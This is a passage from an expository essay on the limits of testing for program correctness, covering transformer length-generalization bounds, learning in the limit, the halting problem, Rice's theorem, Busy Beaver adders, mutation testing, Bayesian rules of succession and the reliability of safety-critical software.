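| Restricted two-layer C-RASP | *T* and number of comparisons *K* | *T* to a power proportional to *K* |
| General C-RASP, two or more layers | length of the program | no computable bound |
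| Fixed-precision transformers | precision, width and depth | exponential in a polynomial of these |

The last two results are from Yang and colleagues, who settled a question that Chen and colleagues had left open. The restricted two-layer programs can't use constants such as the 4 in "the *a*'s outnumber the *b*'s by at most 4". General programs can, so they can check that brackets balance and are never nested more than four deep, which the restricted programs can't. Constants also let them encode polynomial equations in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution. The result extends to transformers that don't round numbers during attention, the step that combines information from different positions, because these transformers recognise exactly the same sets of strings as C-RASP programs.

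Real computers round at every step, and Yang and colleagues prove that transformers with this limitation have a computable bound. The bound grows exponentially with the size of the transformer, and in the worst case no smaller bound is enough. For example, a one-layer transformer of this kind with *p* bits of precision can recognise the strings that contain at least 2<sup>*p*</sup> *a*'s. It answers no on every string shorter than 2<sup>*p*</sup> symbols, so with *p* = 40, a tester would need a string of more than a trillion symbols to distinguish it from a system that always answers no.

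*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives an explicit formula for a sufficient length *C* in fixed-precision transformers that get no separate information about position. Such a transformer keeps all the information it stores about each symbol it reads, so when two of them read the same string, the pair passes through a series of stages without returning to an earlier one. If the two can ever disagree, they disagree on some string no longer than the longest possible series, and *C* is at least that long.

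Testing every string up to length *C* is rarely practical, so Henry and colleagues also consider learners trained on random strings. A random string is sure to be informative only if it takes the pair as far through the stages as it can go. With two symbols and a *C* of 20, at least about one in a million strings of 20 symbols are guaranteed to be informative, compared with 56% of strings of 40 symbols. Doubling the length therefore reduces the number of strings needed for the guarantee by a factor of almost 600,000. However, the guarantee is only of a low error rate on longer random strings, not of full correctness.

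### Learning without knowing when to stop

Context-free grammars have no computable bound, but a learner can still find the right one eventually. In *Language identification in the limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold imagined a learner who receives an endless series of inputs with their right answers, in any order, as long as every input eventually appears. After each example, the learner guesses a rule. The learner identifies the rule in the limit if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it settles permanently on the right one.

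Gold's method works for any class of rules that a program can list, provided each rule is a procedure that always halts with an answer. The learner guesses the first rule on the list that fits all the examples so far. Only finitely many rules come before the first correct one, and each of them gives a wrong answer to some input that eventually appears. Once the examples have ruled them all out, the learner guesses the correct rule and never changes its guess.

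The learner may never be able to announce this success. Suppose the class consists of all finite sets of whole numbers, and the right set is {3, 7}. A learner who has seen the answers for 0 to 100 will guess {3, 7} and never need to change this guess. But {3, 7, 101} and {3, 7, 5000} fit the same answers, and other sets will still fit however many answers the learner sees. Chen and colleagues show that a learner can announce success only if, for every rule in the class, some finite set of answers excludes every other rule.

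A learner can solve this problem if they know an upper limit on the complexity of the right rule and the class has a computable bound. They can then calculate the sufficient length, wait for all the strings up to that length, and announce the answer. For example, someone who knows that an automaton has at most 10 states can announce the answer after seeing all strings of up to 18 symbols. Chen and colleagues prove the converse, that if a learner who knows such a limit can announce success for every rule in the class, then the class has a computable bound.

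Gold's positive theorem covers finite automata, context-free grammars and much larger classes. *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard* (2014) gives the example of the primitive recursive functions, which are computed by programs that fix the number of repetitions of each loop before starting it. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, prove a similar result for functions with limits on computing time, such as all those computable in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input.

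Gold also proved that no learner can identify every computable function in the limit. Suppose some learner could. An opponent can then defeat it by constructing a function that assigns yes or no to each of 0, 1, 2 and so on. The opponent assigns no to each number in turn until the learner's current guess predicts no for the next number. This has to happen eventually, because the function that assigns no from then on is computable, so the learner can identify it. The opponent then assigns yes to that next number, which makes the guess wrong, and repeats the process. The resulting function is computable, since a program can simulate the learner and follow these steps, but the learner never stops making wrong guesses about it.

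Svozil, in *Physical Unknowables*, describes this as faking one function until the guesser commits and then switching to another. There is also no computable limit on how long the guesser must wait to be sure. Any particular computable function can be learned, because some learner always guesses it, but the theorem rules out a single learner that works for all of them. Choosing the questions doesn't help either, as Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) note in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, citing another of Gold's theorems.

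A learner can't just list all programs and guess the first one that fits, because some programs never halt, and the learner can't tell whether a program that hasn't answered yet is slow or stuck. It can't restrict the list to programs that always halt either, because no program can list exactly those. Papazov and Flammarion show that a learner can identify every computable function in the limit if each example comes with a rough upper bound on the number of steps the computation took, since the learner can then reject candidates that take too long. Timing a box's answers would provide this kind of information, but the learner still couldn't announce success.

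### Where the restriction comes from

The answers to a test cannot supply the restriction that would make the test conclusive. If continuations distinguish 50 strings from one another, the automaton must have at least 50 states. But no finite set of answers can show that it has at most 50, because a larger automaton could use extra states to count symbols and behave differently on strings longer than any tested. Similarly, five values of a polynomial can show that its degree is at least four, but not that it is at most four.

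Knowledge of the task isn't enough either, because the restriction has to apply to the system under test. The argument about chords and crossings proves that the right number of regions is a polynomial of degree four, but a box that answers questions about circles might still be using the doubling rule. Addition needs very little memory, but the table program stores a million sums.

Evidence of that kind can come from the system's design or from what is inside it. An engineer who knows a chip's design can count its memory cells and so work out an upper limit on its number of states. Papazov and colleagues got their evidence from inside small neural networks that they had trained to control the reading and writing of digits on a grid. They trained the networks on step-by-step records of sums with at most three digits per number. The networks then correctly added numbers of up to 5,000 digits,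 the longest length tested.

An earlier network had succeeded on random sums a hundred times longer than its training examples but still failed on some sums with long carries. Papazov and colleagues therefore did not rely on such successes. They extracted a finite-state controller from each of the trained networks they analysed and proved that it follows the intended addition procedure for numbers of any length. To extend the proof to the networks themselves, they had to assume that the networks' internal values remain stable over arbitrarily long runs, which they supported with experiments.

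## What undecidability rules out when the code can be read

A program's code determines its output on every input, including untested ones, so reading the code can reveal things that no record of outputs contains. Papazov and colleagues' proof about their extracted controllers is one example. But no general method can read any program and determine whether it adds correctly on every pair of numbers, because such a method would also solve the halting problem, the undecidable problem of determining whether a given program ever stops on a given input.

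### The halting theorem

Suppose we have a program H that, given the text of any program and an input, always stops and correctly reports whether that program would stop on that input. We can use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program *p*, D uses H to find out whether *p* would stop if its input were its own text. D then loops forever if *p* would stop, and stops if *p* would not.

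Now we run D on its own text. If D stops, H must have output no, and if D loops forever, H must have output yes. Either way, H is wrong about D. The same argument applies to any other candidate, since each has its own D, so no program solves the halting problem.

Bédard notes that running a program will eventually confirm that it stops, if it does, but can never confirm that it runs forever. Someone reading the code can recognise simple infinite loops, but there are always more convoluted ones, and no fixed procedure recognises them all.

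The problem is no easier for machines that start on a blank tape. For any program and input, we can build a machine that writes the input on its tape and then runs the program, so a method that worked for blank tapes would work for every program and input.

### Adding until a machine halts

Let M be any Turing machine that starts on a blank tape. M's adder is a program that takes two whole numbers *x* and *y* and runs M for *x* + *y* steps. If M has halted by then, the adder outputs *x* + *y* + 1. Otherwise it outputs *x* + *y*. The adder always stops, because it runs M for at most *x* + *y* steps.

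If M never halts, its adder gives the right sum for every pair. If M halts after *s* steps, its adder is right when the sum is below *s* and too high by 1 otherwise. The adder is therefore correct exactly when M never halts. A program that could decide whether any given program adds correctly could also be used to decide whether any given machine halts, which no program can do.

Bédard proves a similar result about programs that are supposed to add 1 to a number. Each program runs M to the end before adding 1, so it is correct exactly when M halts, and otherwise it never answers on any input. The question is also undecidable for the earlier adders, which never hang, so the difficulty doesn't depend on programs hanging.

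Three machines show what this means for a tester. Two of them hold records for running a long time before halting. S(*n*) is the largest number of steps that a halting Turing machine with *n* states and two symbols can take when started on a blank tape. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof that S(5) = 47,176,870.

| Machine | Does it halt? | What its adder does |
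|---|---|---|
| 5-state champion | after 47,176,870 steps | right for every sum below 47,176,870, wrong from there on |
| 6-state champion | after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps | right for every sum anyone could enter, but wrong eventually |
| Antihydra | nobody knows | right for every sum up to 10<sup>13</sup>, unknown after that |

The 5-state champion's adder is right on about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> pairs, including every pair of numbers with up to seven digits. But it is wrong on more than 95% of pairs of eight-digit numbers. For example, it gives 50,000,001 for 30,000,000 + 20,000,000.

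No feasible test exposes the error in the 6-state champion's adder, because the question that the adder gets wrong is too long to type in. In the notation of the table, 2↑↑4 is a tower of four 2s, 2^(2^(2^2)), which equals 65,536. The number 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of 2s whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), even the smaller lower bound for S(6) known in 2022 is impossible to write out in ordinary digits, because putting a digit on every atom in the cosmos would barely make a start.

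We know this adder is wrong because people have studied the machine's rules. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page explains that simulating machines that run this long requires software that proves general rules about a machine's behaviour and uses them to skip ahead. Reading the code can therefore refute a claim of full correctness that testing could never refute.

Whether Antihydra, a 6-state machine, ever halts is an unsolved problem in number theory. Probabilistic arguments suggest that it never halts, in which case its adder is fully correct, but the page listed the question as open at the end of October 2026. Contributors have run all the unsettled 6-state machines for 10<sup>13</sup> steps, so Antihydra's adder gives the right answer for every sum up to ten trillion.

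Whether some adders are fully correct depends on famous mathematical statements. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Its adder is fully correct exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, that there is no such number, is true. The adder of a 744-state machine is likewise fully correct exactly when the Riemann hypothesis, about how the primes are distributed, is true.

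### How large the test questions must be

Some finite set of tests is conclusive for always-stopping programs of any given length, as with Chen and colleagues' classes of functions, because there are only finitely many such programs. One test for each program that doesn't add is enough, and far fewer may suffice. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that if two programs belong to a finite set, the expected number of tests needed to establish that they are equivalent is at most the logarithm of the number of programs in that set.

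The difficulty is knowing how large the numbers in the questions must be. Suppose a program could calculate, for any length *n*, a limit B(*n*) such that every always-stopping program of length *n* that fails to add gives a wrong answer for some pair with a sum of at most B(*n*). We could then solve the halting problem. Given a machine M, we would write its adder, measure its length, calculate the limit and try every pair with a sum up to that limit. The adder would get one wrong exactly when M halts. No program solves the halting problem, so no program can calculate B(*n*), or anything larger than B(*n*), for every *n*.

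One question is enough to check the adder of any 5-state machine. If the machine ever halts, it does so within 47,176,870 steps, so its adder gets 0 + 47,176,870 wrong. If the adder gets this question right, it is correct on every question. Similarly, 0 + S(6) would be enough to check the adder of any 6-state machine, including Antihydra, where S(*n*) is the most steps an *n*-state machine can take before halting. But nobody knows S(6), and it is too large to enter. As *n* grows, S(*n*) eventually exceeds any computable function.

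### Refuting and confirming

If a program always stops, a tester with unlimited time can try the pairs of numbers one after another. If the program fails to add correctly, the tester will eventually find a wrong sum, but if it adds correctly, the search never ends.

A cleverer procedure can't confirm every correct program either. Suppose a procedure eventually approved every always-stopping program that adds correctly and never approved one that doesn't. We could run it alongside the search for a wrong sum. For any always-stopping program, one of the two would finish, so we could decide whether the program adds correctly, which the adders discussed earlier show is impossible.

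This argument also limits what can be proved. A program can check proofs in a formal theory, so it can list them all. Bédard uses this to derive a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If a theory that proves only truths could prove that each non-halting machine never halts, we could solve the halting problem by running a machine while searching the list for a proof that it never halts. So for any theory that proves only truths, some machine never halts and the theory can't prove it. That machine's adder is fully correct, but the theory can't prove that either.

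Mathematicians have built machines of this kind that halt exactly if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is inconsistent, meaning that its axioms lead to a contradiction. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 748-state construction for the closely related theory ZF, and in October 2026 theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, linked to a 230-state one for ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, the 230-state machine's adder gives every sum correctly. But ZFC then can't prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so it can't prove that this adder is correct. A mathematician who believes that ZFC is consistent can still conclude that the adder works by taking that belief as an extra assumption.

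Programs that might hang are harder to refute, because the tester can't always tell a slow program from a stuck one. Bédard's program for adding 1 is faulty exactly when M never halts. A procedure that exposed every faulty program of this kind would therefore confirm that M never halts whenever that is true, and no procedure can do this.

A device that answered every question about halting would solve the reader's problem. For any program that always stops, the reader could write a second program that searches for a wrong sum and halts on finding one, then ask the device whether the second program ever halts. The device would not solve the problem for a tester who has only a black box. *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning* (Bergadano and Gunetti, 1996) reports a result by Cherniavsky and Smith that, with such a device, a learner could identify every computable function in the limit,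 but finding a conclusive finite test would be no easier. Knowing which programs halt doesn't eliminate the rival programs that agree on every question asked so far.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem extends the result from addition to other properties that depend only on the function a program computes. No program can decide whether an arbitrary program has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do.

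The proof starts with a program that loops forever on every input. Suppose it lacks the property, and let K be a program that has it. For any machine M, we can write a program that first runs M from a blank tape and then, if M halts, runs K on the input. If M halts, this program computes the same function as K, so it has the property. If M never halts, this program loops forever on every input, so it lacks the property. A method for deciding the property would therefore solve the halting problem. If the looping program has the property instead, the same argument works with a K that lacks it.

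"Adds correctly", "stops on every input" and "sometimes outputs 7" are all properties of the function a program computes. "Contains a table of a million sums" and "carries digits" describe the program itself. Merge sort and quicksort compute the same function, so Rice's theorem does not apply to the question of which one a program uses. Some questions about a program's text or execution are easy to decide, such as how many instructions it has or whether it answers 2 + 2 within 1,000 steps.

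Other questions about procedure are undecidable for a different reason. Suppose a program takes *x* and *y* and runs a machine M for *x* + *y* steps. If M hasn't halted by then, the program adds the numbers by carrying. If it has, the program starts at *x* and counts up by one, *y* times. The program gives the right sum for every pair, whichever machine we choose, but it always carries if and only if M never halts. So no general method can decide whether a program always follows a particular procedure, even when we know the program is correct.

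Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, apply Rice's theorem to neuroscience. They argue that a model that reproduces a circuit's inputs and outputs shows what the circuit computes but not how. Under their definition, someone who has reverse engineered a circuit must be able to write a short program that finds the smallest set of changes that would give the circuit a desired new behaviour. Each change alters what one node computes at one moment. The program must be short so that it can't simply store a simulation of the whole circuit. They prove that no program can meet this standard for every circuit, even with complete access to the circuit's wiring and the function at each node. Rice's theorem applies because the desired behaviour is defined by inputs and outputs, even though meeting the standard requires knowledge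 of the mechanism. They also work through some simple circuits for which the task is possible.

### Proofs about particular programs

The halting theorem rules out a single method that can decide correctness for all programs. It doesn't rule out proving a particular program correct, though people sometimes conclude that it does. For any single program, the question "does it add?" is decidable in a trivial sense, because one program prints "yes", another prints "no", and one of them is right. The hard part is finding out which one and proving it.

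The proof for the carrying program is short. Two digits and a carried 1 add up to at most 19, so the program never has to carry more than 1. After it has processed *k* columns, the digits it has written, plus 10<sup>*k*</sup> if it is carrying, equal the sum of the last *k* digits of the two numbers. This is true before the program starts, when *k* is zero, and it stays true after each new column. The program then writes any carry left after the last column, and the result is the sum. The proof covers numbers of every length, and it doesn't involve halting machines because the program doesn't contain one.

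Much more complicated programs also have correctness proofs. To establish S(5), Blanchard and colleagues needed programs called deciders, which try to determine whether a Turing machine halts and can answer "unknown". For example, a decider can report that a machine never halts if the machine returns to an earlier combination of state, tape contents and head position, because it will repeat the same steps forever. The group wrote deciders in the language of the proof assistant Coq, software for writing proofs that a computer can check. Coq verified that whenever one of these deciders reports that a machine halts or never halts, the report is correct.

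The halting theorem applies to the deciders too, so no decider can settle every machine. The proofs establish that any definite answer a decider gives is right, but it may still return "unknown" for some machines. Anyone who relies on the proofs must also trust the implementation of Coq, which is a much smaller assumption than trusting each decider because it has worked so far.

### Choosing which tests to run

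A reader who can't find a proof might use the code to choose better tests. Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, calls a set of tests reliable for a program if it reveals an error whenever the program is incorrect, so a program that passes a reliable set is correct. Howden proved that no procedure can produce a reliable set for every program.

Every program has a reliable set, and the set can be tiny. For an incorrect program, one question it gets wrong is enough. For a correct program, any set is reliable, even an empty one, because there is no error to reveal. But to choose a set, we would have to know whether the program is correct or where it fails. If a procedure could always produce a reliable set, we could determine whether any machine M halts by applying the procedure to M's adder and running the tests.

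In the 1970s, Goodenough and Gerhart looked for a criterion for test sets that would guarantee correctness. It had to be consistent, so that a program that passed one qualifying set would pass them all, and every error had to show up in at least one qualifying set. No computable criterion meets both requirements for all programs, and researchers turned to criteria that a tester can check in practice, as Zhu, Hall and May describe in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997). One is statement coverage, which requires the tests to run every statement in the program at least once.

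One statement in Antihydra's adder adds the extra 1, and it runs only if Antihydra has halted. If Antihydra never halts, no test can run that statement, so a tester can achieve full statement coverage only if the adder is wrong. A tester who has covered every other statement can't tell whether a test that runs this one is hard to find or doesn't exist.

Mutation testing compares a program with slightly altered copies, called mutants. A good set of tests includes, for each mutant, at least one input on which its output differs from the original's. *Using Constraints to Detect Equivalent Mutants* (Offutt and Pan, 1994) illustrates this with a program that finds the smaller of two numbers, *i* and *j*. The program stores *i* as the result, then replaces it with *j* if *j* is less than *i*. The pairs (−1, 3) and (2, 1) expose four of the paper's five mutants. The fifth compares *j* with the stored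 result instead of with *i*. The stored result still equals *i* at that point, so this mutant is equivalent to the original and no test can expose it.

A tester who wants to know when to stop must therefore recognise equivalent mutants. Offutt and Pan report that Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin proved in 1982 that a procedure for generating adequate tests exists if and only if a procedure exists for deciding whether two programs are equivalent. Tests are adequate here if they distinguish a program from every alternative that isn't equivalent to it. The reasoning is the same as in Chen and colleagues' theorem about test lengths, with adequate tests in place of a computable bound.

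In general, neither procedure exists, and Budd and Angluin proved that this remains true when the alternatives are mutants. Many individual cases are easy, but human readers still make mistakes. Offutt and Pan describe an experiment by Acree in which two programmers examined 50 mutants of each of four programs. They were right about 80% of the time, and in 8% of cases they declared a mutant equivalent when it wasn't, which would lead a tester to overlook a possible error.

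Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, assume that a competent programmer's work is either correct or close to a correct program. When a program passes a mutation test, they conclude only that it is correct or "pathological", meaning that this assumption is false. The 5-state champion's adder is pathological, since nobody trying to write an adding program would include a Turing machine that makes the large sums wrong. As with polynomials and automata, the test results can't establish the assumption.

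### Programs with bounded inputs

If a program always stops and has only finitely many possible inputs, its correctness is decidable, because we can try every input and compare the answers with the right ones. For example, suppose Antihydra's adder accepts only numbers up to five trillion. The largest possible sum is then ten trillion, and contributors to the bbchallenge project have already run the machine that far, so the restricted adder is fully correct whether or not Antihydra ever halts.

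A finite check may still take far too long. If the adder accepts every number with up to 100 digits, we would have to run Antihydra for almost 2 × 10<sup>100</sup> steps. At 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second, that would take more than 10<sup>74</sup> years. A proof that Antihydra never halts would make the run unnecessary, but no general method is guaranteed to find such a shortcut. More ordinary programs have the same problem. A program that depends on 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2<sup>100</sup> possible inputs, and at a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 40 trillion years. Reading the code often helps, but every known method for checking arbitrary programs of this kind takes exponential time in the worst case.

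Knowing more about the program can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Budd and colleagues studied decision tables, which businesses use to specify what to do in different circumstances. Each rule in a table gives yes, no or "don't care" for every condition, and lists the actions to take when the rule applies. Each mutant changes a single "don't care" to yes or no. With *n* conditions and *m* rules, at most 2*nm* tests are enough to expose every mutant that isn't equivalent to the original. Budd and colleagues proved that these tests also distinguish the table from every other table with the same conditions and actions, provided that exactly one rule applies to each input, every rule applies to some input, and no two rules prescribe the same set of actions. For 100 conditions and 50 rules, that is at most 10,000 tests instead of 2<sup>100</sup>.

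The tester also has to know which mutants are equivalent, and this can be undecidable even for a table. If one condition implies another, changing the second from "don't care" to "yes" in a rule that requires the first produces an equivalent mutant. But a condition can be any mathematical statement about the input, and no program can decide for every pair of conditions whether one implies the other.

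The requirement that no two rules prescribe the same actions matters too. Budd and colleagues give two four-condition tables that break it. Eight tests expose every mutant of one table, and the other table gives the same results on all eight, even though the two differ on the input no, no, yes, no. For tables like these, they did not know whether any method other than trying all 2<sup>*n*</sup> inputs could guarantee correctness.

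## What repeated and random successes make probable

Even when a tester can neither prove a program correct nor try every input, a long run of right answers makes it likely that the next answer will be right. Whether the run also makes it likely that every answer will be right depends on what the tester believed before it started.

### Laplace's rule of succession

In 1774 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much a run of successes should raise our expectation of another. Suppose a box answers each question correctly with a fixed probability *θ*, whatever happened on the other questions. The tester doesn't know *θ* and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability of *n* right answers in a row is then the average of *θ<sup>n</sup>* over all these values, which is 1/(*n* + 1).

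To find the probability of one more right answer, we divide the probability of *n* + 1 right answers in a row by the probability of *n*. The result, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), is Laplace's rule of succession. After 1,000 right answers it gives 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9%.

The same division gives (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) for the probability that the next *m* answers are all right. After 1,000 right answers, the probability that the next 1,001 are all right is only one half, and the probability that the next million are is about one in a thousand. The probability tends to zero as *m* grows, so full correctness on an unlimited domain has probability zero however many tests the box has passed. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, explain that the assumptions excluded full correctness from the outset. Spreading probability evenly over infinitely many success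 rates gives the single value *θ* = 1 a probability of zero.

Even when a class is finite, Laplace's assumption makes a general law about it probable only after someone has examined nearly the whole class. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) recounts how the philosopher C. D. Broad showed this in 1918. For example, there are a million pairs of numbers below 1,000. On Laplace's assumption, a tester who had seen 1,000 right sums would give the claim that all million are right a probability of 0.1%, and would have to check about 900,000 sums to reach 90%.

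Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, calculated odds of 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 cases all matching the 100 already seen. He admitted that this contradicts our ordinary notions. He explained that the formula leaves out everything we know apart from the run itself, including our long experience that nature follows uniform laws.

### A prior for the general rule

Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch proposed a remedy in 1921, which was to give the general law a probability of its own before any testing. Such a probability is called a prior, and the probability after the results are in is the posterior. Let *p* be the prior for "always right", and spread the remaining 1 − *p* evenly over the success rates, as Laplace did. If the box is always right, *n* right answers in a row have probability 1. If it isn't, they have probability 1/(*n* + 1) on average. Bayes's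 theorem then gives "always right" a posterior of

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/(*n* + 1)).

In other words, *n* successes multiply the odds in favour of "always right" by *n* + 1.

| Prior for "always right" | After 10 successes | After 100 | After 1,000 | After a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.917 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.505 | 0.910 | 0.9999 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.500 |

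*From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) notes that for any prior strictly between 0 and 1, the posterior rises towards 1 as successes accumulate, but no finite number of successes makes it equal 1.

The British scientist J. B. S. Haldane used this approach in 1932 to predict the next answer. With a prior of 0.5, the probability that the next answer is wrong is 1/(*n* + 2)², compared with 1/(*n* + 2) under Laplace's rule. After 1,000 successes, these probabilities are about one in a million and one in a thousand, respectively.

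The philosopher Rudolf Carnap met Laplace's difficulty again in his mid-twentieth-century work on a logic of induction. His system could assign zero probability to a universal law about an infinite domain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he avoided this problem by treating the confirmation of a law as the confirmation of its next instance. That may be enough for someone who needs only one more answer from a box, but it means giving up the claim that the box is fully correct.

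Jaakko Hintikka developed an alternative to Carnap's system in 1966. In Carnap's system, the probability that the next outcome is of a certain kind depends on how many outcomes there have been and how many were of that kind. Wagenmakers and colleagues explain that Hintikka and his successors also took into account how many different kinds had appeared. The hypothesis that the answers are always right can then keep a positive probability until the first wrong answer, when it drops to zero.

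The posterior also depends on how often the tester expects a faulty box to succeed. An even spread over success rates implies that half of all faulty boxes fail more than half the time, and a short run of tests eliminates nearly all of those. Faulty software often fails much less than that. Suppose the tester expects a faulty box to be right 99% of the time on average. Under one of the priors that Wagenmakers and colleagues consider, which can represent this expectation, *n* successes multiply the odds by only *n*/99 + 1. With *p* = 0.01, the posterior after 1,000 successes is then about 0.10, compared with 0.91 under an even spread.

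Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that a success rate, if it is a long-run frequency, can equal 1 despite infinitely many errors. For example, a box that receives the questions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and errs only on powers of ten, makes infinitely many mistakes, but the share of its answers that are right tends to 1.

### Right up to a certain size

In all these calculations, a faulty box errs at random. But a box can also be right on every question up to some size *N* and wrong on everything larger, as the 5-state champion's adder is. Such a box is certain to answer questions below *N* correctly, and so is a box that is always right. Correct answers below *N* therefore leave the ratio between the probabilities of these two hypotheses where the tester set it before testing.

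Suppose "always right" and "right up to *N*, then wrong" each have a prior of 0.01, with the other 0.98 spread evenly over success rates. After 1,000 right answers to questions below *N*, each hypothesis has a probability of about 0.48. The tests have almost ruled out boxes that err at random, but they don't help the tester choose between the two hypotheses.

Testing beyond *N* would eliminate that rival but leave others with larger limits. There are infinitely many possible limits, and their priors can't add up to more than 1, so the limits beyond some point must have a very small combined prior probability. If a box is always right and "always right" has a positive prior, a tester who keeps moving to larger numbers will become more and more confident that the box is always right. How fast this happens depends on how the tester distributed the prior among the limits.

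For example, suppose "always right" has a prior of 0.01 and the other 0.99 belongs to boxes that first go wrong at numbers of *d* digits and fail visibly there. Each length *d* gets a share of 1/(*d*(*d* + 1)) of this 0.99, so one digit gets a half, two digits a sixth and three digits a twelfth. Once the box has passed at every length up to *D* digits, the remaining shares add up to 1/(*D* + 1). The posterior for "always right" is then the same as in the earlier formula, except that *D*, the number of digits, replaces *n*, the number of tests. The tester has to reach 1,000-digit numbers to get a posterior of 0.91, and extra tests on shorter numbers don't raise it. Another prior, such as Solomonoff's weighting of programs by their length, would give a different figure.

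Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrate their rule with Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have checked for every even number up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, giving about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> successes. With a prior of 0.5 and an even spread over success rates, the probability that the conjecture is false would be about 5 × 10<sup>−19</sup>. But the numbers checked are the smallest ones, not a random selection. The same reasoning would make us practically certain that the 6-state champion's adder is always right, although it eventually goes wrong.

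### Failure rates from random tests

Without choosing a prior, a tester can still make the weaker claim that the system rarely fails on questions drawn at random from a stated population. If the failure rate is *r*, the system passes *n* independent random tests with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *r* is 3/*n*, this probability is about *e*<sup>−3</sup>, or 5%. A run of *n* tests without a failure therefore puts the failure rate below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is 0.3% after 1,000 successes and three in a million after a million.

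The 95% describes the method's reliability, since a box with a failure rate of 3/*n* or more would pass all *n* tests at most about 5% of the time. The probability that a particular box has a lower failure rate is a different quantity and requires a prior. With Laplace's uniform prior, it is also about 95%.

The bound applies only to the population that the tester sampled. If the guessing program from the first section passes 1,000 random sums of numbers below 1,000, the tester can correctly conclude that it rarely fails on such numbers, but it still fails on every pair of six-digit numbers. Nobody can spread probability evenly over an endless list, so any random test must either stop at some size or include very large numbers only rarely.

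### Very high reliability

Aircraft controls and other safety-critical systems must fail so rarely that testing can't confirm they are reliable enough. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) discusses a common requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10<sup>9</sup> hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year lifetime would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

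Suppose that a program fails at a constant average rate, and that the observer starts with no information about that rate. If the program has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). This is a slightly different form of Laplace's rule for the next *m* answers. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To get an even chance of another 10<sup>9</sup> hours, we would need 10<sup>9</sup> hours of testing without a failure, which is about 114,000 years.

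A strong prior could shorten the test, but most of the confidence would then come from the prior. In one of their examples, an observer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, and is prepared to test for 1,000 hours, has to be almost that confident before testing starts.

Such a belief would need its own evidence. If a company's methods have produced ten successful products out of ten, Laplace's rule gives the next product an 11/12 probability of success. That is far too low for an airliner, and nobody has a good measure of how similar the new product is to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini also caution that a proof may contain errors, and that the formal description it applies to may not match the real product and its surroundings.

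Finding and fixing faults gets harder as a program improves, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. In their example of a command and control system, increasing the estimated average time between failures from 289 to 1,054 units took nearly twelve times as much testing in total.

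Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be no more than 10<sup>−9</sup>. A system that just meets this standard fails about once in 10<sup>10</sup> hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Statistical models that extrapolate from the faults already fixed don't help enough. For one of the programs they analysed, such a model implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

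They found an exception for systems that receive few inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Many programs that only calculate are even easier to test. At a billion sums per second, a tester could run 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> random sums in about five weeks. If all were correct, that would put the adder's failure rate below 10<sup>−15</sup>. A rate of 10<sup>−15</sup> would be excellent, but an adder for 30-bit numbers would still get more than 1,000 pairs wrong.

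### Long carries

Binary addition shows how a random test can miss an entire type of question. Suppose we add two random numbers, each with 30 binary digits. The lowest column produces a carry only if both of its digits are 1, which has probability 1/4. A column passes on a carry without producing one of its own only if exactly one of its digits is 1, which has probability 1/2. The probability that a carry starts in the lowest column and passes through the other 29 is therefore 1/4 × (1/2)<sup>29</sup> = 2<sup>−31</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>.

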